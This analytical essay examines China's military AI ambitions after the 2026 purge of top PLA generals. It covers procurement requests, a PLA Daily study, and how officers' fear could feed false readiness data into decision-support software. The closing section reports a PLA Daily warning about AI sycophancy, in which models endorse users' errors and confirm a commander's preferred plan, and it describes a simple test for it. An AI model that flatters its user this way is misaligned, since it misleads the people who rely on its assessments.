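The party also has political officers, or commissars, who enforce its ideology in the ranks. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that they have equal authority with the commanders. He thinks this could slow decisions made with AI, since a warning that leaves ten minutes to act is much less useful if two people must first agree. This shared authority also means that a Chinese unit does not clearly separate the people who interpret military information from those who look after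 political aims.

### The removals

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, both members of the commission, were under investigation. Zhang was a vice-chairman and the country's highest-ranking professional soldier, and Liu headed the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. The other vice-chairman, He Weidong, and the head of political work, Miao Hua, had lost their posts in October 2025. China Leadership Monitor traces the wave of dismissals that removed them back to the Rocket Force, the army's missile branch, in July 2023. A fifth member, the former defence minister Li Shangfu, had lost his post earlier.

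That left Xi, whom Lim calls a military amateur, and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. In August, Liu's former post was still vacant. The officer in that post would normally be well placed to tell Xi how much to trust a campaign forecast, whether it came from a staff or a model. Lower down, new full generals had taken over some key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts (CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026)).

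The party's Central Committee met in late October and confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including Zhang Youxia, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). The committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top governing body, but he and Xi remained the commission's only members (ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026)).

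Lim wrote in August that a single such meeting could refill the commission. He inferred from the delay that Xi either accepts the damage to the army's readiness or regards the commission as largely ceremonial. According to Newtalk, Hung Yao-nan of Tamkang University in Taiwan thinks the seats are deliberately left empty so that one man decides what a committee used to decide. The October meeting fits both views but adds little support to either, because the party had not called it to make appointments. Xi may simply be waiting for the 2027 party congress, when he would reshuffle the leadership anyway.

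### Rival explanations of the purge

Xi has not publicly explained why he turned on Zhang and Liu. Outsiders rely on the ministry's brief announcement, some articles in the *PLA Daily* (the commission's newspaper), and much informed guesswork.

| Explanation | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The ministry cited "serious violations of discipline and law" | The phrase can also cover abuse of power and political betrayal |
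| A challenge to Xi's authority | A *PLA Daily* editorial accused both men of trampling on the chairman responsibility system | It does not establish what they did |
| A dispute over how fast to build up the army | Later *PLA Daily* articles | Analysts have to read the dispute into official language |
| A system that keeps producing purges | Dismissals have continued since 2023 | It does not explain why these two men fell when they did |

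MP-IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power* describes the range of offences the ministry's phrase can cover. In *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, Snape uses party and military documents to work out what the two men supposedly undermined, but accepts that this cannot settle why Xi acted. More than one explanation can be true, since a leader may tolerate a corrupt general until they disagree.

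A dispute over the pace of modernisation would matter most for the division between goals and predictions. Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia’s Purge to 2027 Preparations* argues that Zhang differed with Xi over military development and preparations for 2027, the army's centenary. Lim reports a version in which both generals held that forces cannot learn to fight together on a political timetable. The date is a goal, which in China's system is Xi's to set, but Zhang was much better qualified to predict whether the army could be ready by then. If Xi removed him for making that prediction, it would be a severe form of politicisation from above. But nobody has published an assessment that Zhang gave Xi, and no available document shows Xi asking anyone to change one.

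### What the army asked companies to build

The best public evidence on the software comes from the PLA's requests for proposals. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset by hand.

Many of the requests were for sensors, surveillance or targeting, but some were for decision-support systems. One was for software that would record the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict what they would lead to. Another was for a system to help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". A third was for a system that would let a headquarters control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues also found an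 emphasis on helping to allocate resources and set military objectives. Software that proposes objectives goes beyond prediction to judgment, even if a commander approves the result.

The requests show what the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any of the systems worked or entered service. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers had no access to classified requests. The documents they did read have since disappeared from the internet, and the researchers do not cite them individually, so other scholars cannot easily check their interpretation.

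The claim that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps needs other evidence. The report's summary makes this claim, but its later discussion says more cautiously that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in the systems for this reason, and it cites a 2024 article by Bresnick, not a request. *China's AI Arsenal*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), says that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command", but then says only that the PLA "may be tempted" to use the software as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

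A leader could distrust his officers' skill or their loyalty, and each would call for different software. A leader who doubts their skill would buy tools that suggest options and warn of mistakes, and most of the decision-support requests fit this description. A leader who doubts their loyalty would want to monitor them or bypass them when sending orders. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that the leadership "could seek" AI command systems to overcome disloyalty if corruption persists, but she considers such systems a distant prospect. The procurement request that comes closest to checking loyalty is for monitoring mobile phones, with "scoring of and early warning about personnel" who register on dangerous websites, but the researchers could not tell whether the people concerned were soldiers.

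The dates also conflict with the strongest version of the claim. The PLA published the requests at least a year before Zhang and Liu fell, so it cannot have written them to fill the gap they left. The requests do overlap with the first purges, and the leadership's doubts about its officers may predate those purges.

Ordinary military motives would also explain much of what China's military wants to buy. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers. They found that the PLA wants AI to speed up the steps from detecting a target to striking it, as part of an effort to match or surpass the US military by mid-century. Bresnick and colleagues themselves point out that many of the Chinese projects resemble American ones, and the United States buys such tools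 for officers with extensive combat experience. The PLA has hardly fought for decades, so it would have good reason to want simulations and a second opinion even if its leader trusted every general.

Distrust may even limit how useful the software is, because officers who must wait for permission to act gain little from advice that arrives in seconds. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* notes that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from making full use of decision-support systems.

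### Lim's study of the army's newspaper

Lim tested the claim against articles in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and narrowed them to about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. He searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

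| Articles in the *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Link AI to the quality of data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

Most of the rise from 45 to 153 articles affirming the commander's authority is in line with the growth in articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same period. Tripling alone would have brought the number to about 135. The counts do show that articles kept affirming the commander's authority through years of growing enthusiasm for AI. Because the method counts key phrases, it could miscount an article that uses them to describe another country's rules.

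The articles defend the commander's role mainly on operational grounds. References to the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber references to party control by well over 20 to 1. The usual argument is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Lim warns against taking the ratio as proof that the articles' purpose is professional, because officers who defend the commander's role may also be protecting their own standing against political interference.

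He concludes from this that the army has never publicly accepted replacing weak commanders with software, and that anyone who tries it will be imposing it on the army. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs and publishes nothing without authorisation. As Lim says, it cannot be used to tell what officers privately believe, and for the same reason it cannot be used to show that the army and Xi disagree. The defence ministry also said on 11 March 2026 that military AI should stay under human control, though it was answering a question about American practice (Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*).

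Xi could also endorse all 153 of those articles and still rely on software to compensate for his officers. If commanders have to justify themselves to a discipline inspector each time they reject the software's recommendation, they will still formally make the decisions but will seldom reject it. Under the chairman responsibility system, the human with final authority is Xi.

### How fear could spoil the data

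Lim's more original argument is that the software may be given false information. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. If they falsely report that a brigade is ready for war, a decision-support system that uses their reports will repeat the falsehood and make it look precise. Some American analysts at Central Command censored themselves under much milder pressure.

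Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of an army's 100 brigades are ready to fight and always report that they are. In calm years, 4 of the other 40 falsely report that they are ready, and after a purge 30 do.

| | Brigades reported ready | Brigades really ready | Share of "ready" reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm years | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| After a purge | 90 | 60 | 67% |

A planning tool that picks 30 brigades from the list gets about 28 ready ones in calm years but only 20 after the purge, when the army would appear to have 50 per cent more ready brigades than it really had. A staff would normally discover the problem by comparing the reports with exercise results. If officers fabricate those results too, all 90 brigades seem to pass, and the tool looks perfectly calibrated.

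Fear does not always favour lying. An officer who admits that a brigade is unready suffers a penalty A. An officer who hides it suffers a penalty F, but only if someone finds out, which happens with probability d. Hiding the problem pays when

dF < A.

If the penalty for lying is four times the penalty for honesty, officers gain by lying as long as the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. A purge that raises both penalties in the same proportion does not change that threshold. Better inspection would help, as would a leader who does not punish bad news.

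China's leaders know that false reporting happens. The commission's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", according to Lim. He also found the Chinese term for data fabrication 6 times in the newspaper in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. These signs of concern could reflect a campaign against the practice as easily as an increase in it. The reluctance to report bad news predates Zhang's fall. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) had already described Chinese intelligence officers as afraid to give leaders unfiltered assessments. No public evidence shows that a false report has yet distorted the output of a Chinese military AI system.

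The *PLA Daily* discusses data quality in AI and false reporting separately. About 340 articles connect AI with the quality of data, and some give quite technical warnings, for example that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. Between 50 and 70 articles a year mention false or concealed reporting. Lim searched for articles that connected the two subjects and found none warning that officers under pressure might corrupt the army's AI. The newspaper's writers may not have seen the connection, or they may have known that they could not print it because it would blame Xi's own campaign. Lim says that open sources are not enough to determine which is true, but that an army unable to discuss a problem in its own newspaper will find it hard to correct.

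### Why sensors are less exposed

Lim expects false reports to do much less harm to systems for targeting, image recognition and undersea tracking, because their data, such as a sonar recording of a submarine, does not pass through officers whose promotions depend on what it contains. An army could therefore be dangerously wrong about its own brigades and still be quite good at locating an enemy's fleet. Such systems are also among those the PLA sought in many of its published requests, which show a persistent interest in finding American ships and submarines.

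People still affect these systems by labelling the recordings used for training and running the tests that determine whether a system is good enough to field. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that in articles published from 2020 to 2022, Chinese defence experts worried about the PLA's data collection and its weak testing practices. An engineer afraid of reporting a failed test could inflate a detection rate just as an officer inflates readiness. The enemy will also try to fool the sensors, a problem unrelated to Chinese politics.

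Lim's argument applies most to tools that help a commander judge what Chinese forces can do, since such tools would draw on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel. The published requests only partly confirm that the PLA is building them. Many of the requests for strategic decision-making tools emphasise news, social media and other open sources, which officers' reports would not distort. But Bresnick and colleagues warn that a foreign government could flood those sources with false signals.

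Sensors could also expose false reports. If a brigade claims that it trained all month, the army can check that claim against records of how much fuel it burned or how many of its vehicles left the depot. This raises the chance of discovery in the calculation above. Officers could respond by driving empty trucks around, but that takes more effort than filling in a form. Whether AI makes the reporting problem worse, as Lim expects, depends on whether the army uses it mainly to process reports or to check them.

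### Software that flatters its user

The *PLA Daily* has also published an article warning about AI sycophancy, a fault that better data would not fix. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article described AI models that cater to a user's preferences, even endorsing obvious errors. It called this a "severe threat" as generative AI spreads into command, intelligence assessment and war games. Such models can distort assessments and omit alternatives, which can confirm a choice the commander has already made.

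The article attributed the fault to how developers train the models and to human feedback. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers like those rated highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. A general who asks it to confirm that a landing can go ahead in April may get a fluent case for April, while one who asks what could go wrong gets a list of reasons to wait, even though neither has received false data.

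This makes such software a poor remedy for timid officers. A leader who suspects that his staff tell him what he wants to hear might ask a model for an independent view, but reveal his preference in how he phrases the question. The model's agreement would then look like real confirmation, because a model has no career to protect. Morris and colleagues cite other PLA writers who worry about the opposite reaction, a "Tacitus Trap" in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and weaken the authority of the commanders who rely on them.

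Staff officers can test a model for flattery fairly easily by asking it the same question several times, stating a preference for April, then a preference for waiting, then no preference, and checking whether its estimate changes. If it does, someone has to tell the commander that the model's support is very weak evidence for his plan. In an army where officers hesitate to report an unready brigade, they may also hesitate to tell him this.
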